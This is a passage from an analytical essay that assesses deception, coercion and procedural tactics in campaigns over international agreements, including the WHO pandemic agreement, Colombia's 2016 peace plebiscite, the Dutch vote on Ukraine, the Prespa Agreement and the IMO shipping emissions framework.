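In a looser sense, the claim is true of almost any useful agreement, because a government that makes a promise gives up some freedom even if the only penalty for breaking it is embarrassment. Supporters of the compact invited suspicion when they called it a landmark and also assured voters that it changed nothing. Jon Kyl had pressed supporters of the disability convention on the same point. A more convincing defence would admit which choices a government gives up and explain what it gets in return and how it can leave the agreement.

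### Lockdowns and the pandemic agreement

During the negotiations over the pandemic agreement, opponents claimed that it would let WHO order lockdowns and compulsory vaccination. Supporters could not reply that the text was non-binding, because WHO describes it as a legally binding instrument. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025.

The negotiators answered this claim in the text. Under Article 22, nothing in the agreement allows WHO to require countries to "impose vaccination mandates" or "implement lockdowns", as quoted in Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026). Rebel News, a Canadian outlet, opposes the agreement. In 2018, as Rebel Media, it published a video promising to reveal what "they won't tell you" about the migration compact.

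The Rebel News article quotes the clause on lockdowns accurately but objects that Canadian members of parliament would not vote on ratification. Under Canadian policy, a signed treaty goes before the House of Commons for at least 21 sitting days, after which the cabinet decides whether to ratify it. The objection is reasonable, but it concerns how Canada ratifies treaties, not what WHO can do. A single article is poor evidence that the clause changed anyone's mind. Still, legislators can answer the claim about lockdowns briefly by citing the clause, and negotiators gave up little by including it, because no government seems to have wanted WHO to have these powers.

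The sovereignty argument has more force against a separate set of rules, the International Health Regulations. Amendments to the regulations take effect by tacit acceptance, so a government that misses the deadline for objecting can become bound by them. However, the 2024 amendments kept the right to refuse, and the United States used it.

The United States has also left WHO altogether, and says its withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. This was open opposition and passes all three tests. The effect on the agreement could still be large, because a system for sharing vaccines will work less well if a country with a big pharmaceutical industry stays outside it.

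### The unfinished annex

No state has ratified the pandemic agreement. The assembly adopted the main text without an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS), and countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until that annex is finished, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) explains. The annex was due in May 2026, but WHO's members gave themselves another year.

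The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) quotes the Brazilian co-chair as reporting significant progress on access to pathogens and on sharing the benefits. Three more rounds will follow between January and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that governments again promised to finish in time for the assembly in May 2027.

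The dispute concerns a bargain between countries where a new disease may appear and countries whose companies can make the vaccine. A laboratory in a poor country might identify a dangerous virus and upload its genetic sequence to a public database, and a company abroad might then download the sequence and develop a vaccine. If the database does not record who downloaded the sequence, nobody can show that the company used it, and the poor country has no basis for claiming any doses.

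Developed countries are asking for anonymous access to pathogen data, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Developing countries would then have to share their data with no guarantee of getting the resulting vaccines and treatments. Researchers can work faster in an emergency if they don't have to register and sign contracts first, but that speed mainly helps those who will receive the vaccine.

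Cost is another real objection. Article 12 provides that in a pandemic emergency each participating manufacturer should aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of its output as it is produced. The manufacturer would donate at least 10 per cent of its output and sell the rest of that share at affordable prices. A company making 100 million doses a month would set aside 20 million, at least half of them free. Its shareholders may object, and so may the government of the country where the factory stands, whose citizens will want those doses. The annex has yet to define which companies count as participating manufacturers.

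The system also raises real questions about WHO's powers. WHO would hold binding contracts with companies and receive a large share of a scarce product. Negotiators disagree about who should sit on the system's advisory group and whom the group should report to. These are ordinary questions about how to control an international body, and people can take them seriously without believing the claims about forced lockdowns.

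*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), published by the advocacy group Third World Network, describes the September talks as calm but slow. Delegates could not agree on which laboratories and databases should take part, or even on what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential. Some delegations told Third World Network there was no reason to rush when so much was at stake. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, disagreed after the November round, warning that the real deadline is the next pandemic.

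Deliberate delay can fail the procedure test, but these delegations are still negotiating terms that would decide who gets vaccines, and nothing suggests they want to prevent a decision. False claims about lockdowns do not appear to have caused the delay. These claims may matter more if the annex passes in May 2027, because the agreement would then go to national governments and parliaments for ratification.

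## The 2016 referendums in Colombia and the Netherlands

Voters sometimes decide on an agreement directly. In 2016, Colombians rejected their government's peace agreement with the FARC, a guerrilla army, by less than half a percentage point. The Dutch rejected an agreement between the European Union and Ukraine by a much larger margin. Some opponents misled voters in both countries. Both agreements still took effect within eighteen months, the Colombian one after renegotiation and the Ukrainian one with a clarifying statement.

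### Colombia's vote on peace

Although the Colombian agreement was not a treaty between states, it could be rejected after signing just as a treaty can, because the negotiators signed it before anyone at home had approved it. *El plebiscito y los desafíos políticos de consolidar la paz negociada* (Botero, 2017) describes four years of closed talks in Havana, during which the government released little information. President Juan Manuel Santos insisted on a popular vote to give the result legitimacy. Botero thinks this was an unnecessary risk, because peace agreements usually offer former fighters reduced sentences and a place in politics, which many voters dislike. Most governments leave approval to the executive or the legislature.

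Colombians voted on 2 October 2016, days after a lavish signing ceremony. No won by 55,651 votes, with 6,438,552 to 6,382,901, according to the final count from Colombia's election office, Registraduría's *Resultados plebiscito* (2023). The often-quoted margin of about 54,000 comes from the election-night count, which The Guardian (2016) mapped. Ámbito Jurídico (2016) gives an electorate of 34,899,945, so turnout was 37.4 per cent.

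### The campaign manager's interview

Juan Carlos Vélez managed the No campaign of the Democratic Center, the party of former president Álvaro Uribe. Three days after the vote, he told the newspaper *La República* how the campaign had won. Alsema (2016) translated the main passages in *Colombia’s opposition admits to purposely distorting reality to sink peace process*. Vélez said that the campaign "stopped explaining the agreements to focus the message on indignation", because it wanted people to be fed up when they voted. It stressed impunity and taxes to middle- and upper-class audiences, talked about subsidies on radio stations with poorer listeners, and warned voters on the Caribbean coast that Colombia would turn into Venezuela.

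Uribe rebuked him at once, and Vélez backed down. El Palpitar (2016) reports that he apologised for not being rigorous and insisted that the campaign had been transparent. It also quotes him saying that the No side had misrepresented things because the Yes side had done so too. He retracted under pressure from his own party, so the retraction does little to discredit the interview. But Vélez, like other winning campaigners, may have overstated how well the plan worked.

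Most of what Vélez described passes the deception test. Campaigns everywhere appeal to anger and talk to different audiences about different things, and opponents of a 297-page agreement have no duty to explain it. Only knowingly false claims about the text would fail the test.

### What the Council of State decided

Two citizens asked the Council of State, Colombia's highest administrative court, to annul the result, citing the interview. On 19 December 2016 one of its judges, Lucy Jeannette Bermúdez, admitted the case and issued an urgent interim order. She found "engaño generalizado", or widespread deception, and compared the No campaign's claims with the agreement.

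| Claim by No campaigners | What the agreement contained |
|---|---|
| It would abolish subsidies | New subsidies for buying land and for rural housing, and nothing about ending existing ones |
| It would harm pensions | A promise to extend protection to poor old people in the countryside |
| It would impose "gender ideology" | Measures to give women equal access to land, education and politics |
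| Guerrillas would go unpunished | Amnesty for political crimes only; five to eight years of restricted liberty for those who admitted very serious crimes |

The agreement's text shows that the claims about subsidies and pensions were false. The claim of "impunity" was closer to a harsh opinion. The agreement excluded torture, hostage-taking and rape from the amnesty, but someone whose brother the FARC had kidnapped might not consider it punishment to restrict where the kidnapper could live. Bermúdez also counted the warning about Venezuela as a lie, although it was a prediction. Her list of the main lies left out another claim in the lawsuit, that former guerrillas could stand for office, which was true.

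Her reasoning about the effect on voters was weaker. She held that nobody could be expected to prove, vote by vote, who had been deceived, which is fair when the ballot is secret. But she relied on Vélez's interview and what she called common knowledge of the campaign, rather than on evidence about why people voted how they did. She also gave the margin as 0.93 per cent, about twice the real figure.

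On 3 August 2017 the electoral section of the Consejo de Estado set aside Bermúdez's order, over her dissent, because a single judge had no power to admit such a case. The section then closed the case without ruling on deception, since a new agreement had replaced the one the voters rejected. Bermúdez had used an urgent procedure that let her act before the other side was notified, so her order is weaker evidence than an ordinary court finding.

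Even without the court, the evidence of deception is stronger here than for the disability convention or the migration compact, because Vélez, who ran the Democratic Center's No campaign, admitted to misrepresentation and some of the claims were plainly false. His admission covers only that party's campaign. Churches, business people and other committees campaigned for No separately, and Vélez apologised to them for what he had said.

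### Too many decisive causes

A voter who switches from No to Yes changes the margin by two votes. If 27,826 No voters, or one in 461 of the people who cast a valid vote, had switched, Yes would have won by a single vote.

The false claims about pensions and subsidies may well have moved that many people, but so may almost anything else that happened during the campaign. If something moved one voter in 461 towards No, Yes would have won without it, and this can be true of several causes at once. Surveys can't separate these causes, because detecting a shift of 0.2 percentage points would take a sample of about 200,000 people. Another 241,464 people left their ballots unmarked or spoiled them, more than four times the margin.

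Hurricane Matthew, which was passing through the Caribbean, is a rival explanation. En Segundos' *Colombianos rechazan el acuerdo de paz con las FARC por escaso margen* (2016) reports that some politicians blamed it for the low turnout. The electoral council refused a request to keep the polls open two more hours. Alsema writes that hundreds of thousands of people in the region were unable to vote, but gives no source.

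In the eight Caribbean departments, Yes won 59.5 per cent of the valid votes, a lead of 19 percentage points. If the voters kept away by the storm would have split the same way, about 293,000 more of them would have erased the national margin. Turnout there would have had to be 15 per cent higher, which is a large effect for a storm but a possible one. According to Alsema, Uribe's party strongly opposed the longer voting hours. This looks self-interested, but it doesn't fail the procedure test, because the vote went ahead under the existing rules.

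Another explanation is that people were voting on Santos. Álvarez Vanegas and Garzón Vergara (2016), in *Votando por la paz*, called the plebiscite a bad copy of the 2014 presidential run-off, in which Santos had beaten Uribe's candidate, Óscar Iván Zuluaga. Based on the 2014 totals in the Guardian's graphic, Yes received 1.43 million fewer votes than Santos had, while No received only 0.47 million fewer than Zuluaga.

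These totals don't show how many people changed sides. Still, they suggest that No won mainly because its supporters turned out. That fits Botero's account of an overconfident Yes campaign better than the idea that lies changed the minds of large numbers of voters. It also fits Vélez's stated aim of sending angry people to the polls. Abstention was high but not extreme, at 62 per cent compared with an average of 54 per cent in presidential elections since 1990.

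Many voters also disliked the terms. Botero notes that the polls conflicted, but that about half of Colombians did not support the peace process in its final stage. No's share of the vote is therefore unsurprising. Álvarez Vanegas and Garzón Vergara found that Yes won in the remote areas where the war had been worst, while No did better where the state functioned well. In Chocó, a poor department on the Pacific coast, 80 per cent voted Yes. In Antioquia, Uribe's home department, No led by more than 413,000 votes, over seven times its national margin.

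The government and the FARC reopened the talks and changed several parts of the agreement. They signed the new version on 24 November, 53 days after the vote. Santos did not risk a second plebiscite. The Senate approved the agreement on 29 November and the House of Representatives the next day. By the following June, the FARC had handed over all its individual weapons to the United Nations.

### How a turnout quorum rewards staying at home

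To pass, the Colombian agreement needed more Yes votes than No votes, and Yes votes from at least 13 per cent of the electorate, or about 4.5 million people. Opponents gained nothing by abstaining under this rule, because that could not reduce the number of Yes votes.

A turnout quorum, by contrast, can let the smaller side win by abstaining. Suppose the quorum is 50 per cent, and 40 per cent of the electorate favours an agreement, 25 per cent opposes it and the rest will not vote. If both sides vote, turnout is 65 per cent and the agreement passes with 62 per cent of the vote. If the opponents all stay at home, turnout is 40 per cent and the referendum fails, although nobody voted against the agreement.

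Supporters can make the vote valid only by turning out another 10 per cent of the electorate from among people who don't care. Everyone who stays home because they are ill, busy or bored helps the opponents, and nobody can tell afterwards how many non-voters opposed the agreement. A boycott also makes the ballot less secret, since anyone seen at a polling station probably supports the agreement. Opponents of North Macedonia's name change organised a boycott of this kind in 2018.

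Similarly, in August 2018, about 99 per cent of Colombian voters supported each of seven anti-corruption proposals, but all seven failed because turnout was too low. Hardly any proposal has that much support among a whole electorate, so most opponents must have stayed at home.

Abstaining to defeat a quorum is legal, but it comes close to failing the procedure test. Much of the blame belongs to whoever wrote the quorum rule. Colombia instead required a minimum number of Yes votes, which also prevents a tiny minority from deciding for everyone but doesn't reward people for staying away.

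### The Dutch vote on Ukraine

The Dutch turnout quorum gave the treaty's supporters, rather than its opponents, a reason to abstain. A law that took effect in 2015 let citizens demand an advisory referendum on most newly passed laws by collecting 300,000 signatures, but the result counted only if at least 30 per cent of the electorate voted. Campaigners around the website GeenStijl used it to challenge the law approving the EU's association agreement with Ukraine, a treaty on trade and political cooperation that every member state had to ratify.

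On 6 April 2016, 61 per cent voted against the agreement and 38 per cent for it, on a turnout of 32.3 per cent. No voters made up only about 20 per cent of the electorate, too few to reach the quorum alone. The referendum was valid only because Yes voters, about 12 per cent of the electorate, also took part. If roughly one in five of them had stayed at home, the No victory would not have counted. Some supporters had openly considered doing this, but it would have worked only if enough others did the same. Otherwise, abstaining would only have reduced the Yes vote.

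Opponents of the agreement, or people posing as Ukrainians, deceived voters in at least two ways. One was a video that appeared online in January 2016, in which masked men, supposedly from Ukraine's Azov battalion, burned a Dutch flag and threatened attacks if the Dutch voted No. Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public data, linked the video's early spread to accounts connected with a Russian "troll factory" in St Petersburg. Like the Zinoviev letter, the video seemed to show the foreign partner's true intentions.

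The other case concerned the speakers' identities. The New York Times reported in 2017 that a "Ukrainian team" had campaigned for No alongside Harry van Bommel, a Socialist member of parliament, and that its most active members came from Russia or from Russian-speaking parts of Ukraine. Those from Ukraine could fairly call themselves Ukrainians, but presenting Russians as ordinary Ukrainians at public meetings fails the deception test even where their complaints about corruption in Kyiv were true.

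There is no good evidence that either changed the result. Reversing the Dutch result would have required about one in nine voters to switch from No to Yes, compared with one in 461 in Colombia. The margin over the quorum was much smaller, and turnout would have fallen below the required 30 per cent if one voter in 14 had stayed at home. A deception that persuaded nobody could still have mattered by drawing attention to a dull subject and bringing people to the polls. But a threat of terrorism can frighten people into voting Yes or make them suspect a fake, and nobody has measured the net effect.

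The No side had many honest arguments to make. Ukraine had a serious corruption problem, and many Dutch voters feared that the agreement would lead to Ukraine joining the EU. Shortly before the vote, leaders of one citizens' committee told the newspaper *NRC* that they did not care about Ukraine and wanted to strain the relationship between the Netherlands and the EU. Their motive had little to do with the agreement, but they disclosed it in time for voters to consider it.

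In December 2016 Prime Minister Mark Rutte, without asking to renegotiate the text, got the EU's leaders to adopt a decision stating that the agreement did not make Ukraine a candidate for membership, oblige member states to defend the country or give Ukrainians the right to live and work in the EU. Both houses of the Dutch parliament then approved ratification, the Senate in May 2017, over objections that they were ignoring the voters. The agreement entered fully into force on 1 September 2017. Parliament abolished the advisory referendum in 2018.

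### The advantage of saying no

In *Framing the European Union* (2015), the political scientist Ece Özlem Atikcan examined why voters sometimes reject treaties that most large parties support. She compared the 2005 campaigns over the EU's draft constitution in France, the Netherlands, Spain and Luxembourg, partly by interviewing campaigners. She argues that the No side has a built-in advantage because it only needs to raise doubts. It can choose whichever parts of a treaty provoke vivid fears, even if those parts are barely related, while the Yes side must defend the whole text, often in abstract terms.

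A long agreement makes this easier. Suppose a treaty has six controversial clauses, each of which would make 12 per cent of voters reject the whole treaty. Each clause alone is acceptable to 88 per cent of voters, but if the objections are independent, only 46 per cent (0.88^6) can accept all six, and the treaty loses. In practice the same people tend to dislike several clauses, so the treaty would lose less support than this. The Democratic Center's campaign appealed to separate objections when it campaigned on taxes to one audience and on subsidies to another. The negotiators in Havana could not drop an unpopular part to save the rest, because they had bargained on the principle that nothing was agreed until everything was.

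An opponent can defeat the six-clause treaty without lying, by describing each clause to the people who dislike it. The No side can also avoid saying what should happen instead, and so attract both voters who hope for a tougher agreement and voters who want none.

Atikcan also studied countries that voted twice. Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992 and approved it in 1993. Irish voters likewise rejected the Nice and Lisbon treaties before approving them in 2002 and 2009. Before each second vote, the government obtained assurances on the points that had caused the most trouble, such as Irish neutrality. The Yes side now used fear too, warning more concretely about the consequences of a second rejection, and the status quo no longer looked safe.

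This evidence has limits. Governments usually hold a second referendum only when they expect to win it, so three reversals out of three exaggerate how easily a Yes campaign can recover. Atikcan's cases are all EU treaties, and the campaigners interviewed may overrate the importance of campaigns. The advantage is also unreliable. In 2005, after a weak No campaign, about three-quarters of Spanish voters approved the constitution that France and the Netherlands rejected. In June 2016, two months after the Dutch vote, British voters chose to leave the EU despite their government's lengthy warnings about the risks of change.

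## Threats and boycott against the Prespa Agreement between Greece and North Macedonia

The Prespa Agreement of 2018 ended a 27-year dispute between Greece and what is now North Macedonia over the latter's name. Most Macedonian voters stayed away from the referendum on the agreement. Each country's parliament then approved it with barely the votes it needed, while some opponents sent death threats to legislators and attacked their homes. The agreement took effect in February 2019.

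### The bargain and the approvals it needed

When Macedonia left Yugoslavia in 1991, Greece objected that the new country had the same name as a Greek province and might one day claim it. Greece blocked Macedonia's entry into NATO in 2008. The two foreign ministers signed the Prespa Agreement beside Lake Prespa on 17 June 2018. Under the agreement, the country would call itself the Republic of North Macedonia, and Greece would stop objecting to its membership of international organisations. Nationalists on both sides felt cheated, since many Macedonians did not want a new name and many Greeks did not want it to include the word "Macedonia".

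Macedonia had to act first. It would hold a consultative referendum, and then its parliament would vote three times on amending the constitution, with a two-thirds majority required in the first and last votes, according to the election-observation office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (ODIHR, 2019). The Greek parliament would vote only after that. The amendments would take effect only if Greece ratified the agreement, so Macedonia did not risk changing its name and then having Greece reject the agreement.

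### The boycott

In the referendum on 30 September 2018, 91.5 per cent of ballots were in favour, but turnout was 36.9 per cent. The referendum law requires a majority of registered voters to take part, and turnout fell 236,825 voters short.

The largest opposition party, VMRO-DPMNE, called the agreement a "capitulation" but told people to follow their conscience. Seventy-two civic associations and two small parties outside parliament called for a boycott of the referendum, and President Gjorge Ivanov announced that he would not vote. Goran Kostovski, a marketing worker, helped lead the online boycott campaign. He told BIRN, a network of Balkan journalists, for its investigation *Alexander the Bot* that a No campaign made no sense because the government might distort the results. A boycott could also keep turnout below the required quorum.

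The low turnout is a poor measure of support for the boycott, especially because the voter register probably included many emigrants. ODIHR heard that citizens often did not report moving abroad.

The boycott also made the ballot less secret. In 301 polling stations every valid vote was a Yes. The interior ministry received several reports of people filming or photographing voters, apparently to discourage them from voting or to make sure that they did.

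### What researchers found about automated accounts

*Boycott Campaign in Macedonia Features Familiar Characters*, by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, examined about 23,800 uses of the boycott hashtag on Twitter. Retweets made up 80.9 per cent of them, which suggests that many accounts were repeating the words of a few. The high share of retweets does not prove automation, because enthusiastic people also retweet a lot.

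Kostovski's own account is better evidence. He told BIRN that he used automation early in the campaign and that the organisers wanted people to believe Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, was involved. Automated accounts that pose as people mislead readers about how many people hold an opinion, so this part of the campaign fails the deception test. BIRN found that Greek nationalists used similar methods against the same agreement.

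Some of the content was also false, including a story that NATO training would poison people near an army base with depleted uranium. Investigative journalists traced the story to a columnist for Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. One of the journalists told BIRN that the defence minister had spent a week reassuring the public.

Researchers disagree about how much the disinformation mattered. The German Marshall Fund's *How Disinformation Harmed the Referendum in Macedonia* claims that it made many people boycott the vote. ODIHR found that the false stories stayed online, where a small group of Twitter users shared them without reaching a wider audience. ODIHR's finding deserves more weight because the organization monitored ten television channels, and most Macedonians got their political news from television. But the finding does not rule out an effect on people who followed politics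 online.

It is also unclear who ran the accounts. According to Global Voices' *Do Macedonians want their country to join NATO and the EU?* (2018), observers suspected that many new profiles in August were foreign bots. A later study by the Prague institute PSSI, *Infodemics, a snap election, and a (lukewarm) Western welcome*, examined a network that overlapped heavily with the boycott accounts and concluded that locals probably ran it.

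### How supporters campaigned

The Yes campaign had far more money and airtime. The government set aside about €1.3 million for advertisements, and because the opposition refused its 40 per cent share, public money funded only Yes advertisements. Television news gave more than 40 per cent of its referendum coverage to views that were favourable to the agreement or neutral, and about 10 per cent to critical ones. According to ODIHR, the ballot question was whether voters wanted to join the EU and NATO "by accepting the agreement" with Greece, and it did not mention the change of name. The Constitutional Court allowed the question, but voters who wanted both NATO membership and the old name could not express that choice on the ballot.

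Prime Minister Zoran Zaev also appeared to encourage employers to pay bonuses to staff who voted. His party said he was only encouraging higher wages, and a complaint to prosecutors had led to no charges by January 2019.

Foreign leaders also campaigned for the agreement, including the German and Austrian chancellors, the US defence secretary and NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg. Stoltenberg said it was "an illusion" to think the country could reject the agreement and still join NATO. This was heavy pressure, but it passes the three tests, since it was a fair description of what Greece would do and voters knew who was speaking.

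The government had announced before the vote that it would go ahead whatever the turnout. Opponents could still fairly complain that it went ahead despite a low turnout when it would have treated a high one as a mandate.

### The accusations against Russia

Russia's open opposition to NATO's expansion was legitimate, but Greece accused it of interfering secretly as well. In July 2018 Greece expelled two Russian diplomats and barred two other Russians from the country. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Greece expels two Russian diplomats for alleged political interference* summarises press reports that the Russians had encouraged rallies and used local businessmen to bribe officials, Orthodox clergy and members of far-right groups.

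The public evidence was thin. Carr (2018) noted at the time that nobody had specified what the diplomats had done. The Greek foreign ministry later referred to "specific evidence of illegal and irregular activity", as Courthouse News reports, but outsiders could not verify the claim from that statement alone. Russia flatly denied the allegations and expelled Greek diplomats in August, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Expels Greek Diplomats in Retaliatory Move*.

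There is more evidence about payments to Macedonian protesters. The investigative journalism network OCCRP's *Russian Businessman Behind Unrest in Macedonia* (2018) reports that Ivan Savvidis, a Russian billionaire and former Russian MP living in Greece, gave at least €300,000 to opponents of the new name. The recipients allegedly included over a dozen politicians and a group of football hooligans who had taken part in riots in Skopje in June 2018. The reporters saw interior ministry documents and confirmed transfers with financial institutions and some recipients. Savvidis's company group denied the claims and said it would sue, according to Eurasia Review's *Russian Businessman Denies Funding Macedonia Anti-NATO Protests*.

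Zaev damaged his case by saying that businessmen sympathetic to Russia had paid people $13,000 to $21,000 to commit violence. He then conceded that the claim was based on what protesters had told police, which nobody had recorded. Meta.mk reports that the Russian embassy called the claim "sheer conjecture".

*U.S. Spycraft and Stealthy Diplomacy Expose Russian Subversion* (The New York Times, 2018) reports American officials' claim that intercepted communications showed Savvidis working as Russia's conduit. This is the main evidence that Moscow ordered his alleged payments, since the payments alone would not prove this. The claim may well be true, but the public has only the officials' description of the intercepts. If the accusations are correct, secretly funding protests fails the deception test and paying for riots fails the coercion test. There is no good evidence, however, that the money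 changed a vote in either parliament.

### Eighty votes in Skopje

Amending the constitution required the votes of 80 of the 120 members of parliament. Only 71 had declared themselves in favour during the referendum campaign, nine too few. On 19 October the government got exactly 80 votes, including those of eight members elected with the opposition.

VMRO-DPMNE's leaders accused the government of bribery and blackmail, which it denied. Suspicion was strongest about members facing trial over the attack of 27 April 2017, when nationalist protesters stormed the parliament and beat Zaev and other lawmakers, as the Investigative Reporting Lab Macedonia recounts. In December 2018 parliament passed an amnesty for some of the accused, which benefited three opposition members who had voted for the amendments.

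Zaev presented the amnesty as reconciliation, and no court seems to have found that the government traded it for votes, but the timing looks bad. The Carter White House had offered senators public works for their states, whereas the amnesty benefited legislators personally. Formally it was a favour, but for legislators on trial it was close to a threat, because they could expect their trials to continue if the government lost the vote. If the government did trade amnesty for votes, that was worse than most of what the boycotters did.

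Some of the 80 members who voted yes received threats, and the interior minister said that all of them were under 24-hour police protection, according to Protothema's *FYROM Police protect MPs after “name” vote* (2018). Emerging Europe's *As Macedonia’s parliament approves name change* reports that the final vote on 11 January 2019 passed with 81 votes, while VMRO-DPMNE stayed away.

### Threats and attacks in Greece

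Threats against Greek politicians began before the agreement was reached. In March 2018, all 300 members of parliament received threatening e-mails, and the foreign minister, Nikos Kotzias, received a death threat with a bullet, according to Keep Talking Greece (2018).

The pressure grew in January 2019, when the Independent Greeks, a right-wing party, left the government over the agreement. Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras survived a confidence vote by 151 to 148. His party, Syriza, had only 145 seats, so he needed six members from outside the party to reach the 151 votes required for ratification.

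One of them was the tourism minister, Elena Kountoura, who had refused to leave the government with the Independent Greeks. She told the Associated Press (2019) that she had received threatening calls and "photos of dead women". On the night of 23 January, arsonists threw a petrol bomb at the home of Theodora Tzakri, a Syriza member from northern Greece, while her family was inside, but nobody was hurt. Vatican News' *Greek parliament endorses Macedonia treaty* (2019) says that attackers firebombed the homes of at least three members, but a second report by the Associated Press (2019) describes one firebombing and violent demonstrators targeting two other homes.

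These acts clearly fail the coercion test, though nobody seems to have proved who was behind most of them. Other forms of pressure were closer to ordinary politics, such as posters in northern Greece that showed the faces of members of parliament who intended to vote yes, with the question "Will you betray our Macedonia?" Voters are entitled to know how their representatives will vote and to condemn them for it, even if the posters were frightening in that climate. Protothema's *Police arrest Greeks for bill-posting against Prespes Agreement (photos)* (2019) reports that police arrested six people over the posters. If they were arrested for the message rather than for where they put it, the arrests were an attack on legitimate opposition.

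An official of New Democracy, the main opposition party, allegedly sent party supporters the private mobile numbers of Independent Greeks members and asked the supporters to call and urge a No vote. A prosecutor opened an inquiry into threats, according to Greek Reporter's *Greek prosecutor to probe allegations of threats over Prespa vote* (2019). AMNA's *The government accuses ND of terrorising MPs* reports that the prime minister's office accused New Democracy of trying to "terrorize" legislators. Asking people to lobby is not a threat, but giving out private numbers made threats easier, and the organiser could have given out office numbers instead.

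Greece ratified the agreement on 25 January by 153 votes to 146, with one abstention. At least six in ten Greeks opposed it, so many legislators faced sincere anger as well as threats. Some also stood to gain. The LSE points out that members of small parties, who might not have won seats again, could change parties before the coming election. Kountoura won a seat in the European Parliament for Syriza four months after the vote. That does not show why she voted as she did, since she also had many reasons to vote no.

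### Why threats matter most when margins are thin

| Vote | Votes needed | Votes won | Supporters the government could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skopje, 19 October 2018 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Skopje, 11 January 2019 | 80 | 81 | 1 |
| Athens, confidence vote, 16 January 2019 | 151 | 151 | 0 |
| Athens, ratification, 25 January 2019 | 151 | 153 | 2 |

Opponents of the agreement in Skopje needed 41 members of parliament to withhold their votes to block the constitutional amendments. VMRO-DPMNE and its allies had won 51 seats, so they could lose ten members and still block the amendments even if everyone else voted yes. After losing too many members, they needed to win back only one to block the amendments. In Athens, opponents needed to change three of the 153 votes for ratification.

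At such margins, threats can change the result even if they rarely work. Suppose, as an invented example, that eight legislators receive threats and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of giving in. If the government cannot lose any of them, its chance of winning is 0.9 to the power of 8, or 43 per cent. If it can lose two, its chance is 96 per cent. With ten votes to spare, it would win even if all eight gave in.

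Protecting only the eight opposition members in Skopje would not have been enough. If each of the 80 supporters had a 1 per cent chance of giving in, the vote would have been more likely to fail than to pass.

Threatening one person also takes far fewer resources than persuading the public, and a recorded vote lets whoever made the threat check whether it worked. The agreement's success does not show that such threats are useless, because legislators who give in have a strong incentive to say they changed their minds on the merits. The public therefore hears disproportionately about the threats that failed.

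### Why the agreement survived

The first reason is that the referendum was legally only advisory, so the boycott could embarrass the government but could not block the agreement. If the quorum had been binding, the agreement would probably have failed that night, without its opponents needing to threaten anyone.

After that, both prime ministers were willing to give up a lot for the remaining votes. Tsipras gave up his coalition, and Zaev's government relied on members who later received an amnesty. The prospect of NATO and EU membership gave Macedonian legislators a reason to vote yes that was unrelated to Greece. Police protection may also have helped, although nobody can say how many votes it saved. Luck probably played a part too, because the margins were so small.

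The agreement outlasted the governments that made it. New Europe's *Deeply polarised Greece ratifies Prespes Agreement* reports that New Democracy had threatened to block North Macedonia's path into the EU. The party kept to the agreement, however, after winning power in July 2019. By then, abandoning it would have meant breaking a binding treaty and reopening a dispute with a neighbour that had already changed its constitution. North Macedonia joined NATO in March 2020. Joining the EU has proved much harder because France and then Bulgaria held up the accession talks for reasons outside the agreement.

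VMRO-DPMNE returned to power in Skopje in 2024 without renouncing the treaty, though its leaders avoid the new name when they can. At her inauguration that May, President Gordana Siljanovska-Davkova called the country "Macedonia", and the Greek ambassador walked out.

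## Threats against states at the International Maritime Organization

Unlike most of the people who threatened legislators over the Prespa Agreement, the United States government made its threats openly. In October 2025 it published a warning, in its ministers' names, telling other countries not to vote for the Net-Zero Framework, a plan to charge ships for their greenhouse gas emissions. The vote was due at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that writes the rules for international shipping. A week later the members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year, and by early December 2026 they had still not made it.

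### What ships would pay

The IMO has 176 members with one vote each. In 2023 they agreed to bring shipping's emissions to net zero by about 2050, and the framework is their plan for doing so. It covers ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce about 85 per cent of the industry's emissions. It sets two limits on the greenhouse gas a ship's fuel may emit per unit of energy, and both tighten every year (Zaritsky and Patrick, 2026, *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?*). A ship that misses the stricter limit pays a fee into an IMO fund, and one that also misses the looser limit pays more. A ship that beats both earns credits it can sell. The fund would reward the cleanest ships and compensate poorer countries for higher shipping costs.

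The fees would be $100 a tonne for modest shortfalls and $380 for larger ones, according to *The UN's Global Carbon Tax on Shipping*, a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute. If the limits were 80 and 90 grams of emissions per megajoule, a ship might use 400 million megajoules a year (roughly 10,000 tonnes of fuel oil) at 93 grams. It would owe $400,000 for the 10 grams between the two limits, which total 4,000 tonnes, and $456,000 for the 3 grams above the looser limit, which total 1,200 tonnes.

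### Who has to act

The Net-Zero Framework is an amendment to Annex VI of MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. The IMO's environment committee takes most decisions by a simple majority of members present and voting, but IMO explains that adopting an amendment to Annex VI requires two-thirds of the Annex's parties present and voting. Abstentions don't count in either case. IMO gives the number of parties as 108, and the Global Maritime Forum's *A guide to the IMO’s Net-Zero Framework* gives 111.

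An adopted amendment normally goes through tacit acceptance. It counts as accepted after at least ten months unless objections come from a third of the parties, or from parties with half the world's merchant tonnage. Six months later it binds every party that did not object. With 108 parties, 36 governments would have to object to stop it without meeting the tonnage threshold.

Under explicit acceptance, an amendment enters into force only after enough governments have formally accepted it. Suppose the threshold were two-thirds of the parties, or 72. If 40 governments accepted the amendment, 20 governments with small fleets objected and 48 did nothing, it would enter into force under tacit acceptance but fail under explicit acceptance. The default matters most for governments that never get round to deciding, as with the opt-in and opt-out proposals for companies in the Council of Europe's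 AI convention.

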